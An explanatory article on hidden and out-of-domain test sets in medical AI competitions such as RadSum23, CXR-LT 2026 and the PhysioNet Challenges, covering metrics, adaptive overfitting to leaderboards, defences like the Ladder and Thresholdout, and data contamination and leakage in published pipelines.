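# Hidden and out-of-domain test sets in medical AI shared tasks: what leaderboard results show about generalisation

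## What are shared tasks, hidden test sets and out-of-domain test sets?

A shared task, or challenge, is an open competition in which many teams work on the same defined problem and an organiser scores all their entries on the same data. In medical AI, the problem may be to recognise disease on a chest X-ray, detect an infection from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), or summarise a radiologist's notes in a few lines. The organiser publishes the scores as a leaderboard, a table that ranks the entries, and many teams later describe their methods in papers. How much a reader can learn about a method from its rank depends largely on who could see the data used for scoring and where those data came from.

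RadSum23, a 2023 competition in summarising radiology reports, is an example of a shared task. A radiology report has a findings section, with detailed observations, and an impression, which gives the referring doctor the main conclusions. In the chest X-ray track, one of two, teams' models had to write the impression from the findings and the images. Delbrouck, Varma and colleagues, who ran the competition, reported 112 submissions from 11 teams across both tracks in their *Overview of the RadSum23 Shared Task* (2023).

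The X-ray track used 125,417 reports for training, 991 for tuning and 1,624 for a public test set, all from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hidden test set had 1,000 reports from Stanford Hospital in California. These figures come from *e-Health CSIRO at RadSum23* (Nicolson, Dowling and Koopman, 2023), a paper by a team that took part for Australia's national science agency.

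### How a shared task runs

Teams fit their models to a training set, which contains cases with their answers. While the competition is open, they can usually also get scores on a feedback set, a separate batch of cases that shows whether a change helped. Organisers tend to call this the validation set, the development set or the public leaderboard. The final ranking is based on performance on a test set.

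CXR-LT 2026, a competition in recognising findings on chest X-rays, followed this sequence closely (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*). The organisers released 142,928 training images on 24 November 2025. From 1 December to 19 January, teams could upload predictions for the feedback images and see their scores immediately, and 23 teams made 2,475 submissions in total. On 20 January the organisers released the final test images without answers. Each team could submit at most five valid sets of predictions and saw no scores until the competition ended. Of the 72 registered teams, 21 were included in the final ranking.

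A hidden test set is one whose answers the teams never see, though some tasks let them see the inputs. The call for participation in RadSum23, *Shared Task on Radiology Report Summarization (RadSum@BioNLP23)* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2023), set the release of the hidden sets for 6 April and the deadline for 26 April, so for almost three weeks teams had the Stanford findings and X-rays on their own computers and lacked only the impressions. The 2024 successor worked the same way. The organisers at Stanford told teams in a forum post (*[interpret-cxr] Release of public and hidden test-sets*, IAMJB) that the placeholder "to_generate" replaced the answers.

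The George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge 2025 also withheld the test inputs. Teams were asked to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, and the organisers collected code instead of predictions (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025, *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*). They ran each team's training program on the public data, then ran the resulting model on ECGs that no outsider had seen. They scored up to ten entries per team on the feedback set in the main phase, and then one entry on the test set. RadSum23 seems to have been less strict, since Nicolson and colleagues were able to report hidden-set scores for seven versions of their model. This matters because a team that receives many scores can start fitting its model to the test set.

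### Hidden and out-of-domain are separate properties

Test sets also differ in their source, meaning the hospital, hospital group or existing dataset from which the data come. An in-domain test set comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-domain test set comes from a source that contributed nothing to training. Generalisation, in the broad sense, is good performance on any data not used in training, so both kinds of test set can test it, though to different extents. Either kind can be public or hidden.

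| | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | RadSum23 public test set: 1,624 MIMIC-CXR reports. Can test new cases from the training hospital. Cannot rule out tuning to known answers, or test another hospital. | Camelyon17-WILDS: 85,054 tissue images from a hospital absent from training. Can test transfer to that hospital. Cannot rule out tuning to known answers. |
| **Hidden** | CXR-LT 2026, Task 1: 1,400 X-rays from the PadChest collection. Can test new cases from the training source with the answers withheld. Cannot test another hospital. | RadSum23 hidden test set: 1,000 Stanford reports. Can test transfer to Stanford with the answers withheld. Cannot test transfer to a third hospital. |

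Camelyon17-WILDS is an example of the public out-of-domain cell. It belongs to a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, built to study how well models transfer to data from outside their training domain. The model decides whether a microscope image of a small square of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the 302,436 training squares come from three hospitals and the out-of-domain test squares from a different one. Anyone can load the test set and compute every leaderboard metric themselves by following the instructions in WILDS's *Get started*.

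An out-of-domain test set with public answers can still be hard for a model that nobody has tuned on it. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a standard model correctly classified 96.6% of held-out squares from the three training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at two hospitals it had not trained on. The 96.6% is probably too high, because the held-out squares come from the same 30 slides as the training squares.

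For CXR-LT, Dong and colleagues took the test images from PadChest-GR, a part of PadChest that researchers can obtain, and removed overlapping patients from the training set. They withheld the answers during the competition, but they also had to forbid teams from using outside annotations of the same images. Although the training and test images came from the same source, the training labels were generated automatically from written reports, whereas radiologists had reviewed the test labels.

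Researchers use "out-of-distribution" both for data from a new source, as Koh and colleagues do with hospitals, and for diseases that a model never learned to name. Strictly, "out-of-domain" refers only to a new source, and a disease without training labels is an unseen class. In CXR-LT 2026, "out-of-distribution" refers to six findings, including goitre and scoliosis, that had no labels in the training data. Of the test images for these six, 305 came from PadChest-GR, the old source, and only 79 from a collection of the US National Institutes of Health. The winning team's mean average precision (precision summarised over all cut-offs, then averaged over findings) was 0.5854 on the 30 known findings and 0.4315 on the six new ones. Treating that difference as the effect of moving to another hospital would be a serious misreading.

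### Sensitivity, precision, F1 and AUC

Most scores in medical shared tasks are calculated from counts of right and wrong decisions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have a disease, a prevalence of 2%, which is about the rate in the PhysioNet test data. A model flags 50 people, 15 of whom have the disease.

- Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of ill people whom the model flags: 15/20, or 0.75.
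- Precision is the share of flagged people who are ill: 15/50, or 0.30.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), here about 0.43. It is high only if both are.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, covers all cut-offs at once. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (the share of healthy people flagged, here 35/980) as the cut-off for flagging moves. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering 1.

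Precision and F1 both depend on how common the disease is. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people were ill and the model kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate. It would then flag 150 ill people and about 29 healthy ones, and precision would rise from 0.30 to 0.84 even though the model had not improved.

The choice of metric can also change the ranking. In the shorter *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), Dong, Lin and colleagues list an AUC of 0.926 and an F1 of 0.352 for the winner of Task 1, and an AUC of 0.883 and an F1 of 0.450 for the third-placed team. The winner was better at ordering cases from less to more suspicious, but the third-placed team made better yes-or-no decisions at the fixed cut-off of 0.5.

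### What RadSum23 measured, and who won

RadSum23 ranked teams by F1-RadGraph, because a written summary can't be marked as simply right or wrong. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset and language model behind this score. The model marks each anatomical term and each observation in a report, labels every observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent, and links related terms, such as an observation and its location. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) used this output to score generated text. In the version that RadSum23 used, each item consists of a term, its label and whether it is linked to any other term. The score compares the items in the generated summary with those in the radiologist's, and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

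Suppose the radiologist wrote "left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung) and the model wrote "pleural effusion". If RadGraph marks each word separately, the radiologist's text has three items and the model's has two, both of which match. Precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the leaderboard's scale. If the model had written "no pleural effusion", "effusion" would be labelled "definitely absent" and only "pleural" would match. The summary would still score 40, even though it contradicts the radiologist's finding.

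The metric can also score an output too low. In *UTSA-NLP at RadSum23*, Wang, Zhao and Rios (2023) describe a case where the radiologist had written "no radiographic findings to suggest pneumonia" and their model wrote "no acute cardiopulmonary process". The model's output scored zero, although the two phrases are close in meaning.

Wang and colleagues also reproduce the official F1-RadGraph results for the X-ray track:

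| Team | Public test set (MIMIC-CXR) | Hidden test set (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| KU-DMIS-MSRA | 50.96 | 43.20 |
| UTSA-NLP | 51.84 | 42.86 |
| KnowLab | 48.04 | 39.98 |
| shs-te-dti-mai | 49.00 | 38.40 |
| aimi | no score | 32.05 |
| iuteam1 | 39.48 | 27.35 |
| e-Health CSIRO | 44.95 | 23.86 |
| nlpaueb | 36.92 | 23.26 |

UTSA-NLP, the team of Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at San Antonio, came first on the public set and second on the hidden one. KU-DMIS-MSRA, a team led from Korea University with Microsoft Research Asia, came second on the public set and first on the hidden one. The margin on the hidden set was 0.34 points, which could be due to chance. All seven teams with scores on both sets did worse on the Stanford reports, by 8 to 21 points.

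The other track of RadSum23 offers a rough comparison, because both its public and hidden test sets came from MIMIC-III, the database that also supplied the training reports. All seven teams that Wang and colleagues list scored higher on the hidden set, six of them by about two points or less and aimi by almost 14. The tracks differ in more than the source of their data, and the two MIMIC-III test sets may contain different mixes of scan types. Still, it seems that hiding the test set did not by itself lower scores, and that the lower scores in the X-ray track came from the switch to Stanford data.

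It is harder to say how much of that trouble lies in the models, because a raw difference in scores between two test sets reflects both the move to new data and the difficulty of each set. Nicolson and colleagues counted an average of 68 words in the Stanford findings, against 48 in the training reports. RadGraph, the measuring tool, was also trained on MIMIC-CXR. Jain and colleagues found that its F1 for marking terms was 0.94 on MIMIC-CXR reports and 0.91 on Stanford ones, and for links 0.82 and 0.73. Their radiologists also agreed with each other less on the Stanford reports. Scores are not always lower on outside data. Delbrouck and colleagues' 2022 report-writing model, trained on MIMIC-CXR, scored 34.7 on MIMIC-CXR and 41.2 on reports from Indiana University.

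ACL's call had advertised a "brand new out-of-domain test-set from Stanford University", but the competition listed it as the "MIMIC-CXR hidden test set", which suggests that it came from the same source as the training data. The winners' paper, *KU-DMIS-MSRA at RadSum23* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), kept that name but explained in a footnote that the data were not from MIMIC-CXR.

Kim and colleagues concluded from their results on both sets that their method "could generalize to diverse datasets". Nicolson and colleagues used the same two sets and concluded that their own entry "did not generalise well", because it beat the team iuteam1 on the public set but fell behind it on the other. Both teams treated scores and rankings on two test sets as evidence of how a method behaves on new data.

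## Why do organisers hide the test set?

A test score can be too high even when nobody cheats and the organiser marks every answer correctly. If many teams enter, the top score partly reflects luck. If teams also see their scores while still working, they can gradually learn the test answers without learning anything about the disease. Hiding the test set reduces this feedback problem more than it reduces the role of luck.

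### The best of many scores is too high

Suppose 100 teams enter a shared task with a test set of 1,000 cases, and every team's model would be right 80% of the time over an unlimited supply of cases from the same source. On any particular 1,000 cases, a model will do slightly better or worse than that by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 0.0126, so about two thirds of the teams will score between 0.787 and 0.813. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 0.83. If the organiser tested the same model on 1,000 new cases, it would probably score about 0.80.

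A larger test set helps here, but secrecy doesn't, because the calculation already assumes that no team saw a score before it submitted. With 100 equally good entries, the winner would score about 0.90 on 100 cases and 0.81 on 10,000. Changing only the number of entries in the original calculation matters much less, as ten would give a top score of about 0.82 and a thousand about 0.84.

The example exaggerates somewhat, since real entries are neither equally good nor independent. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, and found that the scores of the top 50 submissions rose and fell together when they changed the test cases. The models were probably related and failed on the same photos. When models share failures, an easy set of cases raises all their scores, so luck has less effect on the gap between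 the winner and the rest. But Blum and Hardt also proved that, in the worst case, no way of computing a leaderboard can keep its error below the order of √(log k / n), where k is the number of entries and n the number of cases, even if the teams fix all their entries in advance.

### Learning the answers from the scores

Feedback can do more damage. Imagine a team that knows no medicine and a test set of n yes-or-no cases, for which the organiser reports the accuracy of every submission. The team proceeds as follows:

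1. It submits k lists of answers, tossing a coin for every case.
2. Whenever a list scores below half, it flips every answer in that list, so that 48% becomes 52%.
3. For each case, it takes a majority vote over the k lists and submits the result.

A coin-toss list scores 1/2 on average, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). A normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors from its mean, so after the flipping each list is right on a share of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n of the cases. With 1,000 cases that is 51.3%, which is hardly worth having. The vote adds these small advantages together. On any one case, the number of correct votes exceeds half by 0.4k/√n on average, and it varies with a standard deviation of √k/2. The average lead is therefore 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations, and the majority is right with probability

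Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. After 200 submissions on 1,000 cases, this is Φ(0.36), or about 64%. After 1,000 submissions it is 79%. On new patients the team would still be tossing coins.

This is an extreme case of adaptive overfitting, fitting the quirks of a test set by using repeated scores on it. Blum and Hardt analysed a close variant, in which the team discards the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, and proved that the gain is at least of the order of √(k/n). They also tested it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which were used to calculate the leaderboard score. That score improved quickly with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about half. Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, made no real difference.

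A team that keeps every change that raised its test score, and drops every change that lowered it, can keep changes that helped only by chance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this problem with random data. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases (cases set aside for checking), each with 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label unrelated to them. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training cases, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout cases, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout cases, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking a finding on held-out data is usually good practice, but this score was inflated because the analyst used the same holdout cases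 to choose the measurements and to score the classifier. The analyst also checked thousands of measurements against the holdout cases, far more checks than most leaderboards would allow.

### Defences, and what each guarantees

The simplest defence is to limit the number of submissions. With ten scores on 1,000 cases, the voting trick reaches only 53%. A limit alone does not guarantee protection, because the gain depends on the number of submissions relative to the number of test cases, and a team can get around the limit by opening extra accounts.

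Most organisers therefore also keep a separate final set, on which they score each team once or a few times after the feedback has ended. If a team fixes its entry before anyone scores it on a final set of n cases, the chance that its score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n), however much the team overfitted to the feedback set. With 1,000 cases, the score is within 0.043 of the true accuracy with at least 95% probability. For 100 such entries, the margin that covers all their scores at once with the same probability is only 0.064. The winner's score will still tend to be too high, for the reason given earlier. An organiser who wants an unbiased figure for the winner has to test it on another set.

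The guarantee also weakens if the organiser reuses the same set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) says that repeatedly reporting scores slowly leaks information about the test set, and gives the example of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

Blum and Hardt wanted to keep the feedback itself honest. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better:

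1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 0.01, and stores the team's best error rate so far, say 0.20.
2. The team submits a new model. If its error rate is not below 0.19, the leaderboard goes on showing 0.20, and the team learns only that it has made no clear progress.
3. If the error rate is below 0.19, say 0.183, the leaderboard shows it rounded to the nearest step, here 0.18, and this becomes the new best.

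If the step is 0.01, an error rate can fall by a full step at most about 100 times, which limits the number of different feedback histories a team could receive. Blum and Hardt counted these histories and applied the usual statistical bound to every model a team might submit in any of them. With a well-chosen step, the displayed score stays, with high probability, within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true error rate of the team's best model, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test cases. This holds for any number of submissions, even if the team chooses each one using all earlier feedback.

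The Ladder's bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, which is its attraction. On 1,000 cases, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 12%. However, the bound is not very reassuring for test sets of the size used in medicine. Even if the constant is 1, it is about 0.23 for 100 submissions on 1,000 cases, so the theorem alone wouldn't rule out an error of 20 percentage points. The Ladder did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step, by showing a new score only if it beats the old one by more than a standard error of the difference. Under the voting attack, its scores were no more inflated than the best of k random lists would be by luck. On 1,785 real submissions to the photo competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

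The Ladder also has weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so if someone has ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many cases. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the exact score of the best model so far, which is the only thing the Ladder reveals. The paper proposes reporting an estimate from randomly resampled test cases instead.

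Dwork and colleagues designed their algorithm, Thresholdout, for analysts who want to ask many kinds of question about a holdout set, such as how accurate a model is or how strongly a measurement correlates with the disease. The algorithm computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, and together the two kinds of noise limit how much the answers can depend on any single case.

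With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth as long as the budget lasts. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout cases, provided that few questions reveal overfitting. The constants are again a problem, because meeting the theorem's conditions for 1,000 questions, with a budget of ten, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, requires roughly 70 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the theorem's values for direct use. With looser settings and 10,000 holdout cases, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their noise experiment, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find 20 measurements that were related to the label.

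Thresholdout also requires the model's performance on the training data, which an organiser who receives only predictions for the test set can't compute. This may be partly why medical shared tasks such as CXR-LT 2026 and the PhysioNet Challenges have relied on submission limits and a separate final set.

### How much the organiser conceals

Limits and final sets control how many scores a team receives. Organisers also have to decide what else teams can see.

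At a minimum, organisers withhold the answers and release the inputs, as RadSum23 did for 20 days. This is cheap, and teams can use whatever computers they like. But a team with the inputs can read them, write answers by hand, or adjust its model to their style, and the longer it has them, the more it can do. Kaggle usually releases all the test inputs at the start and shuffles the feedback cases with the final cases so that teams can't tell them apart.

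An organiser can instead hide the inputs as well and ask for code, which rules out writing answers by hand. The PhysioNet Challenge 2022 worked this way, like the later one on Chagas disease. Teams had to detect heart murmurs, and predict whether a full examination would find abnormal heart function, from recordings of heart sounds. Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues (2023) report in *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* that teams sent their programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers ran them on their own cloud account, one patient at a time. This made more work for everyone, and 306 of the 779 entries failed to train or to run.

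Because the organisers also reran the training, they could check whether a model had learned from the public data at all. They shuffled the training labels, retrained the models on part of the training set, and scored them again. A model that learns from its training labels should do much worse after this. Of the 53 working entries, 18 either crashed or scored at least as well as before. However, rerunning the training does not make feedback harmless, because a team can still use its earlier scores to choose the settings it writes into the code.

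Finally, an organiser can withhold the source of the test data. A team that knows the hospital can look for public data from it or copy its reporting style. RadSum23's organisers, by contrast, named Stanford in the call for participation. Withholding the name matters most for an out-of-domain test set, which is meant to show how a model performs on a source its developers did not prepare for. But readers can't judge what the result applies to until the organiser reveals the source.

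### What happened in real competitions

An extreme example comes from a 2016 contest run by the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Teams had to tell from CT scans and clinical data whether a throat cancer was linked to human papillomavirus (HPV). Many used radiomics, which means calculating large numbers of shape and texture measurements from a scan. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* (Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team leading the public leaderboard had a perfect AUC of 1.0 there but came last on the private set with 0.52, about what guessing would give. The winner scored 0.92 on the private set and had also done well on the public one.

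The organisers split the 165 test patients at random into two halves of about 82. Only 14.9% of all patients in the contest were HPV-negative, which leaves about 12 in each half. A model needed only to rank those 12 below everyone else to get a perfect AUC, and teams could submit twice a day. Elhalawani and colleagues attributed the leader's drop from an AUC of 1.0 on one half to 0.52 on the other to overfitting. This seems right, because both halves came from the same hospital with the same share of HPV-negative patients, and the drop is far too large for chance. The winner's result wasn't just luck either. The AUC of a model with no skill has a standard error of about 0.09 on such a set, so the best of nine such models, one for each entrant, would score only about 0.63.

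McDonald, Gales and Agarwal (2024), in *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, report that the ranking in the PhysioNet Challenge 2022 changed considerably between the feedback set and the final test set. They had won first prize in both tasks, so they were not excusing a poor result. They attribute the change to teams tuning their models to a feedback set that was too small to be representative. It held 10% of the data, or about 150 patient visits, and each team could receive up to ten scores on it in the main phase.

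That is plausible, but the two sets also differed in prevalence. In the feedback set 38.3% of patients had an abnormal outcome, against 50.7% in the test set. The organisers had matched the sets on the variables in the data, but they obtained the outcomes only after the first phase of the competition had ended, which may be why these came out so uneven. (Murmurs, which they had labelled from the start, were present in 18.1% and 20.8%.)

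The official score for the outcome task was an estimated cost per patient, which depends heavily on prevalence. By the organisers' formula, a useless program that refers every patient to a specialist would cost about 13,840 per patient on the feedback set and 15,080 on the test set, so its score would be 9% worse even though the program hadn't changed. Two teams finished with almost exactly the test-set figure and an AUC of 0.5. A worse score on the test set is therefore weak evidence of adaptive overfitting here. Changes in rank aren't much better evidence, because a change in prevalence hurts models that miss many ill patients more than it hurts the others.

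Some teams did badly because they overfitted the training set, which had nothing to do with the leaderboard. A hidden test set is good at exposing this. McDonald and colleagues calculated that 19 of the 39 officially ranked teams did worse on the outcome task than a well-chosen random classifier, though many of these had done far better on the training data. McDonald and colleagues' own model had a cost of 11,050 on held-out parts of the training data and 11,144 on the hidden test set. With so few cases in the feedback set, careful testing on the 942 training visits was probably a better guide than the leaderboard. Reyna and colleagues mention that a few teams chose a final entry with a lower feedback score because they expected it to generalise better.

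The best evidence that adaptive overfitting is usually a small problem comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), which compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle normally splits the test set at random, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones point to adaptive overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, which the study examined most closely, the average gap was within two percentage points and about equally likely to favour either set. The top 10% of submissions, which should have adapted most to the public set, showed some signs of overfitting, but in the four largest competitions the gap was only about one point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reviewed 15 years of Kaggle data and likewise concluded that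 the platform's models generalise well on average.

Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and these are the ones that most resemble medical tasks. One had a non-random split. Three had very small test sets, with 90 public cases in one and 100 and 209 private cases in the others. The fifth had about 4,000 test recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so the number of patients can matter more than the number of recordings. Roelofs and colleagues also found almost all the large gaps in Kaggle's "in-class" competitions, which may get less quality control. The HPV contest ran on the same in-class service and had only nine entrants, and a threshold of 1,000 submissions tends to leave out contests that small.

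### When to expect which result

Comparing the number of scores with the number of cases reconciles these findings. The table below applies the random-vote formula to four competitions. One of them, described in *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* (Rafi, Nogina and colleagues, 2024), asked teams to predict gene activity from DNA sequences. Teams received up to 20 scores a week on 13% of the test data, and the other 87% was kept for the final ranking. The last column is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes yes-or-no answers scored by accuracy, and most of these competitions used other metrics.

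| Competition | Cases in the feedback set | Scores one team could receive | Accuracy of random voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV radiomics | about 82 | 60 (one month at two a day) | 75% |
| PhysioNet 2022, main phase | about 150 | 10 | 58% |
| Gene activity | about 9,200 | 120 (six weeks at 20 a week) | 54% |
| The one with the most submissions among the 34 Kaggle accuracy competitions | 249,344 | 100 (assumed) | 51% |

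Teams had plenty of room to overfit in the HPV contest but almost none in the big Kaggle competition, despite its 35,247 submissions. Teams' ordinary behaviour also helps limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt point out that a team is in effect running the Ladder on itself if it uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest model is clearly better than its previous best.

A change in rank between two test sets does not by itself show overfitting. When many teams have nearly the same score, small random differences between the sets can reshuffle the ranking, so Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis. On 150 cases, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.6 is 0.04. In the PhysioNet outcome task, the top ten teams' accuracies on the test set spanned only about 0.05, so considerable reshuffling between the two sets was to be expected even without overfitting.

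Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but note that a reliable recommendation would need a broader study. The final test sets of the medical tasks described so far are much smaller: 1,000 reports for RadSum23, 1,400 images for the main task of CXR-LT 2026 and about 470 patient visits for PhysioNet 2022. A set that small is poorly suited to giving teams repeated feedback, but it can still give an unbiased score, with a wide margin of error, if the organiser uses it only once.

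### A fair estimate for one source

All the guarantees in this section assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases to which the score is meant to apply. A hidden in-domain test set can meet this assumption only for its own source. The HPV winner's AUC of 0.92 is an estimate for patients like those MD Anderson treated between 2005 and 2012. The PhysioNet 2022 scores are estimates for mostly young patients from two screening campaigns in one Brazilian state, all recorded with the same model of electronic stethoscope. Roelofs and colleagues found little adaptive overfitting and suggested that differences between the training and test data may be the more pressing problem.

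The 2016 PhysioNet Challenge was also about heart sounds. McDonald and colleagues note that in its largest dataset, healthy and ill patients had been recorded with different devices. Some models learned to recognise the device instead of the disease. Even if an organiser sets aside a random part of such a dataset, hides it perfectly and scores each team once, a model that recognises the device will still score highly, and its score will correctly estimate how well it does on more data collected in the same way.

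## How can a hidden test set leak into the models it is meant to test?

Submission limits and separate final sets control what a team learns during a competition, but they do not prevent contamination. Contamination occurs when test cases, or information about them, reach a model in some other way before testing. A team can cause this unknowingly, for example by training on a public dataset that contains copies of the test images.

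### Copied scans and shared patients

Papers on recognising brain tumours in MRI scans routinely report accuracies above 98%, and most of them rely on a few datasets that users have reposted on Kaggle. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, 2026) planned to train models on one of these datasets and test them on another. When they checked for overlap, they found that one contained most of the other, so they turned the project into a search for contamination.

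They looked for copies as follows:

1. Shrink every image to 64 × 64 grey pixels.
2. Subtract the image's average brightness, then rescale the pixel values so that their squares add up to one.
3. Multiply two images pixel by pixel and add up the products. The result is their correlation, which is 1 for identical pictures and stays close to 1 if someone has resized, brightened or recompressed one of them.
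4. Count a test image as a copy if its correlation with any training image is at least 0.98.

The correlation threshold for counting two images as copies has to be high because all brain scans look alike. In the most widely used dataset, Nickparvar, the median test image had a correlation of 0.92 with its closest training image. Of the 1,600 test images, 460 (29%) passed the threshold, and 432 still passed when it was raised to 0.995, so most of them are probably real copies. In a second dataset, SARTAJ, 259 of 394 test images (66%) had a copy in the training set, and 88 of those were byte-for-byte identical to a training file. The same search found no copies in a collection of children's chest X-rays. A common alternative, which compares 64-bit codes computed from the images, wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in that collection.

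This search can't detect when two different slices show the same tumour. Many of the scans come from an older release of 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, with each slice labelled by patient number. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 of the Nickparvar test images back to that release, and 192 of these came from patients who also had slices in the training set. They couldn't trace the other 1,399 test images, so the extent of patient overlap across the whole test set is unknown.

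Some datasets also contain images copied from others. The Nickparvar dataset's documentation lists SARTAJ as a source, and the dataset contains 83% of SARTAJ's 3,264 images. A paper that trains on Nickparvar and reports "external validation" on SARTAJ therefore tests mostly on images from its training dataset. Removing the overlap leaves only 559 SARTAJ images.

### What the stable scores do and do not excuse

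Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network on the Nickparvar training set and scored each with and without the 460 copied test images. Removing the copies raised balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, by 0.009 on average. The paper reports this as −0.009 because it subtracts the new score from the old one. The best network scored 0.950 both times, the weakest rose from 0.589 to 0.622, and the ranking of the nine stayed the same.

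This suggests that copies in the test set did not raise the published scores. It is weaker evidence that the networks hadn't memorised anything, because the two scores are for different sets of images. The weaker networks did worse on the copied images than on the rest, which suggests that the copied images are harder. The strongest networks did about equally well on both, perhaps because they are better, or perhaps because memorising the copies made up for the difficulty. Vangala and colleagues tried to measure the difficulty with two models that had not trained on these datasets, but the copied images were easier for the model built for biomedical images and harder for the general-purpose one. A cleaner experiment would be to remove the copies from the training set instead, retrain the networks, and score them on the same 460 images.

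The stable scores also don't show that the networks recognise tumours. In Nickparvar, the scans with and without tumours came from different collections, so any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the answer. A feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical connection with it is called a shortcut. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy in separating scans with tumours from those without was 0.959, compared with 0.967 for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 0.989 for the best network. The networks aren't given the file properties, so this result doesn't prove that they use the shortcut, but they could learn the traces that resizing and compression leave in the pixels. Deleting copies from the test set does not fix this problem or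 remove the shared patients.

### Five leaks in an autism pipeline

Information about the test cases can also get in through the way a team processes its data. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, took apart a pipeline for detecting autism that had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.999. It combined two questionnaire datasets with brain scans of 871 people from 17 sites, which show how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. They found five leaks:

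- In both questionnaire datasets, the label was an exact function of the ten answers. A toddler counted as positive with a total of four or more, an adult with seven or more.
- The pipeline kept whichever version of its network did best on the site that it was supposed to hold out for testing.
- It fitted the weights for combining its models on the same people it then scored.
- Some of the "predictions" it combined were random numbers generated from the true label.
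- It corrected for differences between scanners using data from all sites, including the held-out one.

Ubaida and colleagues closed the leaks in stages:

| Stage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| As reported | 0.999 |
| Questionnaires removed | 0.637 |
| Real predictions used, and no selection on the held-out site | 0.557 |
| Combining weights fitted without the held-out site, and a better system reported | 0.646 |
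| Scanner correction fitted on the training sites only | 0.632 |

The questionnaires account for most of the inflation. Strictly, they are a flaw in the task design rather than contamination, because a model can work out the label from the answers without having seen the test cases. The next stage closed two leaks at once and lowered the score by eight points, but the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from each. The score then rose only because the paper switched to a better system. A separate comparison on one system suggests that the leak in the combining weights was small, since it raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.697.

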